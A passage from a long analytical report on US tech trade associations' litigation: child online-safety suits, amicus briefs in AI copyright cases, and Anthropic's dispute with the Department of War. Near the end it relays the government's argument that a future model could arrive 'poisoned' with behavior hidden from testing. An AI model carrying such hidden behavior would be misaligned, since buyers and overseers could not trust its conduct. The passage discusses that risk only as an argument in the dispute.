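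NetChoice's members do not always agree. Meta told senators in 2024 that it supported a federal law requiring app stores to get parents' approval before children under 16 download apps. NetChoice campaigns against one such bill, the App Store Accountability Act, which would put the burden on companies that run app stores, such as Google and Amazon. Unlike the Internet Association on antitrust, NetChoice has taken a position against one of its best-known members, and Meta has remained a member. CCIA has also opposed app-store laws in court. It sued Utah over one in February 2026 and failed to persuade the Supreme Court to stop Texas from enforcing another, as Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand* reported.

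### Where the method fails

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on content moderation, the Supreme Court made facial challenges harder. A challenger must now identify the full range of situations a law covers and show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The Court sent both cases back because nobody had done this analysis. The Techdirt collection *facial challenge*, by Masnick and Gellis, reports that the Florida case was heading for trial in June 2026, five years after a judge first blocked the law.

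To satisfy *Moody*, associations need detailed facts about many services, but the more a case depends on facts about particular members, the harder it is to meet the *Hunt* requirement that members need not take part. The dispute over California's law on "addictive feeds" shows the problem. The law bars platforms from giving minors personalized feeds without a parent's consent. NetChoice sued in November 2024 (*Complaint*, 2024), and a trial judge refused to block the feed rules.

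On September 9, 2025, the Ninth Circuit agreed with the trial judge, holding that NetChoice could not bring an as-applied challenge without its members' participation. Whether a feed counts as a company's own expression depends on how its algorithm works, so the answer varies from platform to platform. A feed that reflects a company's editorial choices may be protected speech, but one that merely responds to what a user clicks on may not be. NetChoice's facial challenge failed as well, because it had not shown that the law's unconstitutional applications predominated. Crowell & Moring's client note *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) describes the ruling as a warning that associational standing may be hard to establish for technology companies.

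About two months later, on November 13, 2025, Meta, TikTok and Google sued in their own names. TikTok pointed out that no court had decided whether the feed rules were constitutional as applied to any particular platform, and Meta said it was suing to get an answer. Meta compared its choices about what to show users to a library's choices about how to order its books. The companies had to explain their own feeds to a judge, which NetChoice could not do. By September 2026 the three were appealing to the Ninth Circuit, and the associations had moved into a supporting role, with CCIA and SIIA as amici.

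In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit raised a similar objection to NetChoice's challenge to California's design code. It found that NetChoice had not shown, on the evidence before the court, that a requirement to estimate children's ages was unconstitutional on its face. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) counted this as the court's "third rebuke" of NetChoice's broad challenges. EPIC, a privacy group, is a committed opponent of NetChoice, but its complaint about thin evidence matches what the judges wrote.

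### The states' case for protecting children

The states say these laws regulate a dangerous product and only incidentally affect speech. Arkansas compares its Act to laws that keep children out of bars, where people also talk, and describes an account as a contract, which states have long restricted for minors. In the State of Tennessee's *Statement on Today's NetChoice v. Skrmetti Oral Arguments* (2026), the attorney general blamed social media for higher rates of depression, anxiety and self-harm among children, and for exposing them to predators. California's attorney general accused the companies of using addictive designs to raise profits. At the Ninth Circuit hearing on feeds, Judge Ryan Nelson suggested that addictive algorithms might be "actually worse than a carcinogen".

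NetChoice answers that bar laws regulate drinking, while Arkansas singles out platforms because people communicate on them. It relies heavily on the Supreme Court's 2011 decision striking down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors without a parent's consent. It also says the laws burden adults, who must prove their age too. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. That ruling encouraged the states, but the Texas law covered only material that is obscene for minors, and most of what teenagers see on YouTube is not obscene for them.

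Few people in these cases deny that protecting children is a compelling aim, but they disagree about whether the laws restrict more speech than they need to. Most trial judges have found that they do. In the Ohio case, Clay applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and still found that requiring a parent's consent imposed only a "marginal burden" on speech, as MediaPost's *NetChoice To Ask SCOTUS To Block Ohio Parental Consent Law* reported. Judge Alice Batchelder agreed only with the result and Judge Kevin Ritz dissented, so the opinion is a weak precedent for other states.

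To show that Minnesota could protect users without a mandatory warning, NetChoice's complaint describes its members' voluntary safety measures, including Meta's parental supervision tools, TikTok's default limit of one hour a day for users aged 13 to 17, and guides for parents from Snap and YouTube. Litigation gives the companies a reason to keep these measures, since a judge may ask what alternatives exist, but a ruling for NetChoice would not require them to do so. AI developers could likewise cite their published safety frameworks as evidence that a legal safety duty is unnecessary.

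### Chatbots, companions and AI disclosure

As of late November 2026, no association, including NetChoice and CCIA, appears to have sued over a law on AI chatbots, AI companions or AI disclosure. The cases featured on NetChoice's litigation page in October concerned social media, online speech and taxes. Its latest suits challenge New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a Vermont law, both about children online (Dickerson 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). Associations have mostly fought state laws on frontier AI safety by lobbying.

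In chatbot cases, states have tended to be the plaintiffs and companies the defendants. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in 2026 over its service Character.AI. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called this the first state action against an AI chatbot. A company sued by a state can raise the First Amendment in its defense, but an association cannot take over that defense and can only file an amicus brief.

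Individual plaintiffs have had little success so far in challenging AI laws. A Minnesota politician sued over the state's ban on political deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images or recordings of real people. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit held that she had standing but refused to block the law because she had waited 16 months to ask, according to Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026).

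Elon Musk's xAI sued California over a law that requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law while the case continued, faulting the company for its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI could at least describe its own data, whereas an association challenging the same law would have to speak for several rival developers, who would be reluctant to give it the details the judge wanted.

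## Amicus briefs in the AI copyright cases

AI companies disagree about safety law and chip exports, but their interests mostly coincide on copyright. If developers needed a license for every book, song or news article they trained on, all of them would have to pay, so a technology association can oppose such a rule without offending its members. Since August 2025, CCIA has joined briefs for the AI side in five major cases, and NetChoice has done so in four of them.

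They all argue that training is fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four statutory factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. The purpose and the market effect usually matter most. In assessing purpose, judges look especially at whether the copying was "transformative", meaning that it gave the work a new purpose.

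### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Its training material drew on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service write for each opinion. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge, left fair use to a jury in 2023 but changed his mind and ruled against Ross in *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

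When Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, ten amicus briefs supported it and twelve supported Thomson Reuters, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. CCIA, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice filed a joint brief for Ross. The Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance, the Copyright Alliance and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) supported Thomson Reuters. Disney and four other film studios signed a brief in their own names, but no frontier developer signed one in its own name.

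According to MediaPost's *Tech Groups Side Against Thomson Reuters In AI Copyright Battle*, the three tech associations argued that Ross's use had given the headnotes "new meaning and purpose". The Third Circuit disagreed on September 29, 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross's use was "minimally transformative at best", because Ross had trained its system to do what Westlaw does, and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes both passages. The court also held that headnotes are original enough for copyright.

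The Third Circuit's decision in Thomson Reuters v. Ross was the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Rights holders quickly applied it to chatbots, as Madigan (2026) did for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, which had supported Ross, complained in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are few ways to express an idea.

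The ruling binds trial courts only in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Ross's product also competed directly with Westlaw, whereas a chatbot trained on novels is a different kind of product from the novels. But the court treated training as an intermediate step toward a commercial product, and a judge could say the same of any chatbot.

### Bartz v. Anthropic and the trillion-dollar claim

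*Bartz v. Anthropic* began as a lawsuit by three authors whose books Anthropic had used for training. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. In July he let owners of the pirated books sue as a class, and in August TechNet and its four co-signers asked the Ninth Circuit to review that decision. *Training on Trial* (2026), an article in the copyright society's journal, traces the later settlement to the piracy finding.

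The associations' complaint depends on statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim without proving any loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The table multiplies these amounts by the 482,460 works on the settlement's final list and, separately, by the roughly seven million pirated files that Anthropic had downloaded.

| Amount per work | 482,460 works | 7 million files |
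|---|---|---|
| $750 (usual minimum) | $362 million | $5.3 billion |
| $30,000 (usual maximum) | $14.5 billion | $210 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if willful) | $72.4 billion | $1.05 trillion |
| $3,109 (settlement average) | $1.5 billion | $21.8 billion |

CCIA (2025) said that Anthropic's liability "could reach $1 trillion", which it compared with the GDP of Switzerland. Reaching that figure would require the maximum award for willful infringement on each of the seven million files.

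The class was much smaller than that. Alsup had limited it to books that had a standard identifying number and whose owners had registered the copyright in time. Many of the files were also duplicates. Nobody had the final list in August 2025, but CCIA could already read the limits in Alsup's order.

TechNet's central claim was that class certification deprives AI companies of the chance to defend themselves. Even the smaller count of 482,460 works supports part of that claim. If Anthropic had put the risk of a maximum award at only 5%, its expected loss would have been $3.6 billion, more than twice what it paid to settle. The full $72.4 billion was more than Anthropic had ever raised from investors, so a single bad verdict could have bankrupted it. A company in that position may settle even if it has a good defense, and then no higher court considers the defense.

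Without a class, though, most authors could not sue, because few would hire a lawyer for a federal lawsuit worth $750, or even $3,109. Anthropic could also have paid less at trial, since the minimum award for the works on the final list was about a quarter of the settlement.

Anthropic agreed to settle in late August 2025, before the Ninth Circuit had decided whether to hear its appeal. Alsup gave the $1.5 billion deal preliminary approval in September. The average payment per work is about four times the minimum for statutory damages and 2% of the maximum. TechNet had also warned that the class order would discourage investment, but Anthropic raised $13 billion a week after it announced the settlement. The fundraising is an imperfect test of that warning, because the settlement removed the risk that might have worried investors.

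### Song lyrics and novels in California

CCIA filed its April 2026 fair-use brief in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*. Music publishers brought the case in October 2023, alleging that Anthropic had used their song lyrics to train its chatbot, Claude. AI Progress and NetChoice joined CCIA's brief (CCIA, 2026). Chamber of Progress and Engine filed a separate brief for Anthropic, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, filed a third on its own (EFF, *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026).

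At a daylong hearing in October 2026, Judge Eumi Lee suggested that AI-made "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But at a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about which outputs were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In early November, apparently in a separate suit, a judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

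MediaPost's *Tech Industry Backs Anthropic In Copyright Battle With Music Publishers* reported that, after learning of the publishers' allegations in the lyrics case, Anthropic strengthened the guardrails that stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted material. The pressure to do so came from the plaintiffs, while the trade associations were defending Anthropic. None of the five cases concerns a developer's published safety framework.

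*In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* is a suit by book authors against MosaicML, which trained language models, and its parent company, Databricks. On August 27, 2026, CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice filed a joint amicus brief, as they had in the lyrics case, and Chamber of Progress filed another with EFF. Judge Charles Breyer scheduled argument on fair use for October 30.

### The OpenAI cases in New York

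In April 2025 a judicial panel sent about a dozen suits against OpenAI, some of which also name Microsoft, to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The plaintiffs include *The New York Times* and the Authors Guild. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and on November 6 he approved 56 amicus briefs, more than twice as many as in Ross. Hendrix (2026) sorted many of them by side in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Stein had not yet ruled.

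CCIA, NetChoice and TechNet filed a joint brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft. The image and video companies Midjourney and Runway signed a brief in their own names, and so did the investor Khosla Ventures. Publishers, the recording industry, the actors' union and the Writers Guilds supported the plaintiffs. The economist Joseph Stiglitz also supported the plaintiffs. In 2002, CCIA had used a declaration by Stiglitz to argue for a tougher judgment against Microsoft.

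### The argument over each factor

The associations say that training has a different purpose from reading or listening because it uses works to find patterns. In their lyrics brief, they called training "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has been asked to evaluate", according to MediaPost. Anthropic made the same argument, saying that musicians write lyrics as art while the company uses them to teach Claude how language works.

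The Association of American Publishers and the Authors Guild replied in the lyrics case that such training is not transformative, as Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026) reported. The News/Media Alliance, which represents news publishers, had argued in Ross that earlier rulings favoring new technologies did not apply (N/MA (2025)). The best known of these rulings let Google scan millions of books for a search tool that showed short snippets. That tool helped readers find books, but a chatbot can answer a question so fully that nobody opens the article. Even so, the AI industry's associations are ahead on this factor. Alsup found training transformative, and so did Judge Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar suit by authors. Ross lost largely because its product had the same purpose as Westlaw.

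Some plaintiffs argue that training on pirated copies can never be fair use, whatever its purpose. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), filed in the Mosaic case, gives the fullest answer. It argues that a user's good faith has little or no place in the fair-use test, citing a leading copyright treatise's example of a reporter who lies to get a politician's private papers. It adds that a rule about where data came from would endanger open collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers used in at least 64% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023.

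The brief is right that Alsup expressed only "doubts" about whether piracy could ever be excused, and did not decide the training question on that basis. But it plays down his holding that Anthropic's pirated library was infringing, a ruling that cost the company $1.5 billion.

The associations' case is weakest on the nature of the works, because copyright protects highly creative writing, such as novels and lyrics, more strongly than facts. The associations answer that models use only what copyright doesn't protect. NetChoice called this "the data embodied in copyrighted works", and the law firm Constantine Cannon, which represented Chamber of Progress and Engine, wrote that models draw on factual elements and not on protected expression. Bibas decided this factor for Ross because headnotes are only slightly creative, but he still rejected Ross's fair use defense.

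The amount copied is a difficult issue for the associations because developers copy entire works. Their best reply is that the public never sees most of that material. The Mosaic brief cites MIT research showing that the more data a model trains on, the less any single example affects an output, but that research was on generated images and Mosaic is about text. Lyrics are an even harder case because they are short and appear on many websites, so a model is more likely to memorize them.

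The two sides disagree most sharply about the market factor. Both accept that a model that reproduces a protected book can harm the book's sales, but they disagree about lost license fees and competition from new works.

Rights holders say that unlicensed training undercuts an existing licensing market. The Association of American Publishers and the Authors Guild pointed to creators who are signing licenses with technology companies, and OpenAI has paid News Corp and other publishers for their material. In Ross, Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. EFF and Chamber of Progress call this argument circular, because owners can lose a fee only if the law entitled them to charge one. They also call licensing impractical at the scale of Common Crawl, which holds more than 9.5 petabytes of web pages, and cite the law professor Matthew Sag, who filed a brief in New York supporting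 neither side. Licensing is clearly possible with large publishers but much harder with millions of small websites, and rights holders have not explained how a startup would manage it.

The other claim, market dilution, is that AI will produce so many competing books and songs that human authors can no longer earn a living, even if no output copies any particular work. Chhabria took this seriously in *Kadrey*, warning that AI could "flood the market", as PYMNTS reported. He still ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of it. Alsup had dismissed the idea two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. RIAA, the National Music Publishers' Association and six other music groups focused on the market factor in their brief in the lyrics case, according to their law firm, Pryor Cashman.

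The associations answer that copyright protects authors against copying but not against competition. The Mosaic brief gives the example of a model that trains on a Bridgerton novel and then helps someone write unrelated romances. It argues that the author may lose sales but has no right to stop books that don't copy hers. It also cites the novelist Naomi Novik, who learned to write through fan fiction and later published fantasy novels that competed with the ones she had learned from. The brief adds that if users do infringe, courts already have separate rules for deciding when the maker of a tool is responsible.

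This is a strong reading of past cases, since courts have generally looked for substitutes for a particular work. But Novik could write only one book at a time, and Chhabria was worried about the volume of works AI can generate. Precedent does not settle whether that difference matters, and the evidence may decide it. Plaintiffs in later cases can try to supply the sales data that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs lacked.

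### Who signs with whom

The table lists the main briefs for the AI side. A plus sign joins groups that signed the same brief.

| Case | Briefs for the AI side | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | CCIA + Chamber of Progress + NetChoice; EFF + American Library Association + Association of Research Libraries + Internet Archive + Public Knowledge + Public.Resource.Org; Authors Alliance | Ross lost on appeal, September 2026 |
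| Bartz v. Anthropic | TechNet + AI Progress + CCIA + Consumer Technology Association + Engine | $1.5 billion settlement |
| Concord v. Anthropic | NetChoice + Chamber of Progress (on an early injunction); CCIA + AI Progress + NetChoice; Chamber of Progress + Engine; EFF | Fair use argued, October 2026 |
| In re Mosaic | CCIA + AI Progress + NetChoice; EFF + Chamber of Progress | Argument scheduled for October 30, 2026 |
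| In re OpenAI | CCIA + NetChoice + TechNet; Consumer Technology Association + American Library Association + Association of Research Libraries; Chamber of Progress + the musician Trevor Lawrence Jr.; Engine; EFF; Public Knowledge; Authors Alliance | Fair-use ruling pending |

SIIA, BSA and ITI are missing from these lists. SIIA represents digital information businesses as well as software companies, so a brief for either side could have divided its members. It may have stayed out for that reason, as the Internet Association did on antitrust.

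Chamber of Progress has signed briefs with NetChoice twice, and also with CCIA, Engine and EFF. Its brief with EFF is the most surprising, because EFF often campaigns against large technology companies over privacy. Both want broad fair use, but for different reasons. EFF has defended it for decades on behalf of remixers, researchers and archivists, and a rule about the source of training data would affect those groups too. Chamber of Progress represents companies that sell AI, including many of its partners, according to the brief. The brief does not name these partners and gives little information about who funds such filings.

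The partnership probably helps Chamber of Progress more than EFF. EFF has more than 30,000 members, and its lawyers represented both groups. The brief uses chemists, journalists and people with disabilities as examples, and argues that costly licensing would leave AI to the few companies that can afford it. Some of those companies, including Google, have funded Chamber of Progress. The argument may still be correct, and a judge is likely to find it more persuasive from EFF than from Chamber of Progress. The alliance looks limited to this case, since EFF filed alone in the lyrics case and again in New York.

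The Consumer Technology Association's brief with the two library groups probably has a similar explanation. Libraries depend on fair use to digitize and search their collections. Device makers have depended on it since 1984, when the Supreme Court held that Sony could sell video recorders because home taping of television was mostly fair use. A ruling that narrowed fair use would hurt both groups, though neither needs OpenAI to win. The association could presumably have signed with CCIA and TechNet, as it did in Bartz, but libraries added a different kind of support.

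Rights holders build alliances in the same way. In the lyrics case, record labels and music publishers signed the *Brief of the Recording Industry Association of America* (2026) with the Black Music Action Coalition, the Artist Rights Alliance and other musicians' groups. Artists and labels often disagree over pay, but both want AI companies to need permission.

Some of the briefs also share lawyers. Victoria Noble of EFF worked on its filings in Ross, the lyrics case and Mosaic. On the other side, Pryor Cashman represented both the RIAA group and the law professors who supported Thomson Reuters in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025). The tech associations have used several firms, including Givens Pursley in Bartz, but their arguments barely change. CCIA said in announcing both its lyrics and Mosaic briefs that copyright exists to promote progress,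 not to shield business models from competition.

### Have the briefs changed anything?

No court in these cases appears to have credited an industry association's brief. Courts often use arguments without naming their source, so the results are a better test of the briefs' influence. Those results are not encouraging for the associations, as the Third Circuit rejected their view of Ross and the Ninth Circuit never ruled on class certification in Bartz.

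NetChoice and Chamber of Progress did get one result they had asked for when Lee refused in March 2025 to order an early injunction against Anthropic. But Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that she found the publishers' request overbroad and unnecessary to prevent irreparable harm. The associations had warned mainly about damage to AI development. Alsup's dismissal of market dilution also resembles their position, but Anthropic was making the same argument in its own defense.

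In October 2025, Chamber of Progress also wrote to Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, asking the administration to intervene in the copyright cases. It estimated that AI companies could owe up to $1.5 trillion and called this an existential risk. That total assumes damages of $150,000 for each of ten million works. At the average rate Anthropic paid, ten million works would cost about $31 billion, a large sum but one the biggest companies could pay.

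On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement in the New York litigation urging Stein to treat training as fair use. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* notes that this appears to be the government's first direct intervention in these cases. The department called *Kadrey*'s treatment of the market factor "deeply flawed", according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). The associations make a similar argument, although the department added that its reasoning does not necessarily cover what models produce.

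Chamber of Progress got what it had asked for, but there is no evidence that its letter was the reason. Trump had said in July 2025 that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book they used, and by March 2026 the administration officially held that training does not violate copyright law. Axios reported that the filing surprised both the Copyright Office and the patent office, and that no career antitrust lawyers signed it. Senior officials, who had heard from AI companies directly, seem to have driven the filing.

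Ross quickly brought the statement to the Third Circuit's attention. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defense, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reported. The court ruled against Ross later that month.

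## Trade associations in Anthropic's case against the Department of War

In the copyright cases, the associations defended something nearly every AI company wanted, but in 2026 four of them supported Anthropic in a dispute over limits that its competitors had not insisted on. Anthropic refused to let the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. CCIA, ITI, SIIA and TechNet told two courts that the label was unlawful, arguing mostly from procurement law and taking no position on the limits themselves.

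### How the dispute began

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which at first caused no trouble. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a defense agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, and cannot change or shut down a model already running on military systems.

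In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei also argued that existing law does not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

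On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats treated Anthropic as both dangerous to national security and indispensable.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About ninety minutes later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Anthropic received formal notices under two statutes on March 4. Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, covers sensitive military information systems. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law, covers nearly all the information technology an agency buys. No other American company has received this designation, according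 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It challenged the Section 3252 designation before Judge Rita Lin in the federal trial court in San Francisco, and the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears all claims under that section.

### Who filed and who stayed out

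ITI acted first, with a letter dated March 4 that objected to the label but avoided naming Anthropic. CCIA, ITI, SIIA and TechNet then filed a short joint brief in Washington on March 16, a longer one on April 22, and another in San Francisco on June 16. ACT, the app developers' association, filed separately in Washington in March and April and in San Francisco in June (ACT, 2026).

Chamber of Progress instead joined four groups that came to the case as defenders of free speech. In San Francisco, it signed EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Cato Institute and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. The same five groups had filed together in Washington.

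NetChoice, BSA, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association and the Frontier Model Forum do not appear on the Washington docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Forum does not lobby, so its absence means little. NetChoice's absence is more striking, because it regularly accuses state governments of violating the First Amendment and Anthropic was making the same accusation against the federal government. The US Chamber filed nothing in Washington, although Anthropic said it was suffering retaliation and the Chamber had cited the risk of retaliation when it backed NetChoice against Louisiana.

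OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceXAI filed nothing there in their own names either. Google and Amazon had a direct stake, since Anthropic's disclosure statement in San Francisco listed Google and Amazon Web Services as affiliates. Some private companies did file in San Francisco. But employees of OpenAI and Google asked to file a brief in their personal capacities on the day Anthropic sued.

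On April 22 alone, supporters of Anthropic filed fifteen briefs in Washington. The signers included 149 former judges, former heads of the military services, Catholic theologians and former defense secretary Leon Panetta. Only one amicus supported the department.

### What the four associations argued

In the June brief, CCIA's *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026), the four associations said they had an interest in the case because many of their members sell to the department and many use Claude to build what they sell. They said that the label left these companies uncertain, would discourage American innovation and would help China export its own AI. They did not mention that Anthropic was then a member of ITI. In a footnote, they said that nobody except the associations, their members and their lawyers paid for the brief, which would be true even if Anthropic's dues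 had helped pay for it.

The April brief, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations* (2026), disclosed that the associations also wanted the D.C. Circuit to confirm that Anthropic could bring its First Amendment claims there. They explained that they and their members are often involved in First Amendment cases over age checks, algorithmic feeds and social media bans. For them, the case was also about protecting the kind of lawsuit that NetChoice and CCIA bring against states.

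The associations' main argument starts from a 1994 law that requires agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable. Buying this way gets the government new technology faster, and in return it mostly accepts the seller's standard terms. The associations said that if officials can answer a disagreement over those terms with a national-security label, companies will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk. They added that Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and that the department had no evidence that Anthropic was one.

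The associations also accused the department of skipping required steps. Before using Section 3252, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, make a written determination, find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. Hegseth announced the result on social media before taking these steps. The associations compared the outcome to debarment, the formal exclusion of a contractor, which requires notice and a chance to respond. Regulations forbid agencies from using debarment as punishment.

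They pointed to the department's conduct as a sign that the security concern was a pretext. The department called Anthropic an urgent risk while ordering the company to keep supplying Claude for six months. After the determination was final, a department official also emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The brief describes how the label affected other contractors. Companies use Claude to test security, find software vulnerabilities and write code at every level of their products, and they often cannot tell afterwards which lines it wrote. A contractor therefore has to ask "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" The department told contractors to certify within 180 days that they had complied, but the associations said officials wanted answers within days or weeks. Some members expected replacing Claude to take at least six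 months.

The associations also asked whether a cloud platform that hosts Claude alongside dozens of other models could keep hosting it for customers with no government connection. Amazon and Google run platforms like that. The brief doesn't name them or any other member, contract or cost, so a judge had no way to check the examples.

Another weakness of the June examples is that the associations blamed the burdens on the Section 3252 designation, which Lin had suspended in March. The government was obeying her order, but the Section 4713 designation, which was not before Lin, remained in force and probably caused much of the compliance work members were still doing in June. The associations had reused large parts of their April brief, and changing the section number made their account of the cause less accurate.

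### Whether they defended Anthropic's restrictions

The associations' June brief never mentions mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous warfare. It refers instead to "commercial terms and conditions" that the department considered too restrictive, so a reader who knew nothing else about the case could think the dispute was over payment or warranties. At the end, the associations conceded that the government may contract "on whatever terms it prefers".

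The trade associations' argument indirectly protects safety commitments. If the government cannot punish a company for its contract terms, a developer can insist on a safety restriction and risk losing only the contract. But the argument protects a cap on liability in the same way, and it does not help a developer make the military accept a restriction.

In fairness to the associations, Anthropic was not asking for more than this in court. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor, and Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose one. The D.C. Circuit also requires lawyers who file a separate amicus brief to certify that it is necessary. Four associations with many government contractors among their members were better placed to explain procurement than the failings of AI in combat.

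Other supporters did discuss the dangers of the technology. In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill debate among the people best able to understand AI and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which have long opposed government surveillance, supported Anthropic in Washington from March, when they filed the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Their interest in the restriction on surveillance does not depend on whether their members sell software to the Pentagon. The trade associations gave the First Amendment about one page out of seventeen, and much of that page concerned their own members' speech.

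Disagreement among the members probably explains much of this. OpenAI belongs to both ITI and TechNet, and it announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department's other vendors never raised the same concerns. Endorsing Anthropic's restrictions would have implied that some of the associations' members had accepted unsafe terms, but every member could agree that the government should follow its own procurement rules.

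ITI backed Anthropic against the Pentagon, whose label was costing other ITI members money. It did not back Anthropic in the later fight over chip exports, where Anthropic's position would have cost other members money. ITI did not take up a policy that Anthropic wanted for safety reasons in either case.

### The government's answer

The department said that Anthropic was trying to control military decisions. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael claimed that Anthropic's terms would give the company an "operational veto". He wrote that Anthropic had said at a meeting that the department would have to call it in real time for permission to go beyond a restriction. He also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that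 use.

The government's technical argument changed during the lawsuit. Michael first said that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to installed models, government lawyers focused on the risk that a future version could arrive "poisoned". They conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. They said the difference was a loss of trust in Anthropic, caused partly by its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

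The government answered the procedural objections by saying that Section 3252 deals with sensitive matters, and that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration within 30 days or go to court. It denied that it had debarred Anthropic and called any procedural errors harmless. It also argued that negotiating a contract is not protected expression, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. It asked both courts to defer to the department's predictions about security.

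The concern about trust has some merit, because a buyer cannot tell from a model's weights how it will behave, and tests can miss behavior that a developer has hidden. The associations said that the department had found no evidence of a problem, which is a weak reply to a claim about hidden problems. But distrust is a better reason for choosing another supplier than for telling every military contractor to end its business with Anthropic. The government eventually conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to issue that order and stopped defending it.

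The only amicus supporting the government in Washington was Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. No company or trade association backed the department there.

### Two courts, two results

| | San Francisco | Washington |
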